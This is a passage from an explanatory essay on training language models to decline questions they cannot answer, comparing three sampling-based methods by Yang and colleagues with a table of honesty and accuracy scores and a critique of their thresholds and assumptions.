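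- In the basic method, the model counts as knowing the answer if at least one of the ten samples is correct. Its training example is then one of its own correct answers, and otherwise a refusal.
- A second method uses the same threshold but adds a statement of confidence, in numbers or words, based on the share of correct samples.
- A third method has no threshold. It keeps all ten samples as training examples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal.

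For *Fight Club*, the basic method would almost certainly teach the model to say "Fincher" without a hedge. The second would teach it to say it is about 40% confident and answer "Fincher". The third would typically produce four examples that say "Fincher" and six refusals. A model that learned those proportions exactly would never name the wrong director, but it would tell some users that it can't answer and give others the answer without a hedge.

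To evaluate the results, Yang and colleagues compared each trained model with the original. They averaged how often it declined questions that the original had failed and how often it avoided declining questions that the original had answered correctly. The table gives percentages for the 13-billion-parameter model on new trivia questions:

| Training | Declined where the original failed | Declined where the original was right | Honesty score | Accuracy |
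|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| None, but a prompt allows "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Threshold of one in ten | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| All ten samples, wrong ones replaced | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The methods that use the proportion of correct samples had higher honesty scores than the bare threshold. The third method scored highest, but it made the model refuse more of the questions it could have answered.

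A threshold of one correct sample in ten is very low. A model that answers each question correctly 5% of the time would pass on about 40% of questions, and one that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions would pass on 99.9% of them. Trivia questions with names as answers reduce this problem because a model is unlikely to guess the right name by luck. Fincher's 40% share passes this threshold but fails the one used by Calderon and colleagues, which requires more than half.

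The method also treats a wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. Yang and colleagues think a wrong answer to a general knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to express a false belief, and they assume that the model isn't lying. The stable errors in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini make the first assumption doubtful for newer models. If a model wrongly named Coppola in all ten samples, the training would teach it to say that it can't answer, although MASK would record a firm belief in Coppola based on its neutral questions. This may well make the model more useful, but it is odd to train a model in honesty by teaching it to disown what it believes.

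The training and the evaluation can also classify the same question differently, because the training draws ten samples while the evaluation takes a single answer at temperature zero. Suppose the original model gives one-token answers, with a wrong name 40% of the time and the right one 30%. The ten samples will almost certainly include the right name, so the training treats the question as known. But the answer at temperature zero is wrong, so the evaluation gives the trained model credit for declining.

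Every threshold for answering implies a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. By the penalty formula, answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10% makes sense only if a wrong answer loses one ninth of the points a right answer earns. At the AA-Omniscience penalty of 1, the threshold should be 50%, so a model that samples its answers should decline to say who directed *Fight Club*.
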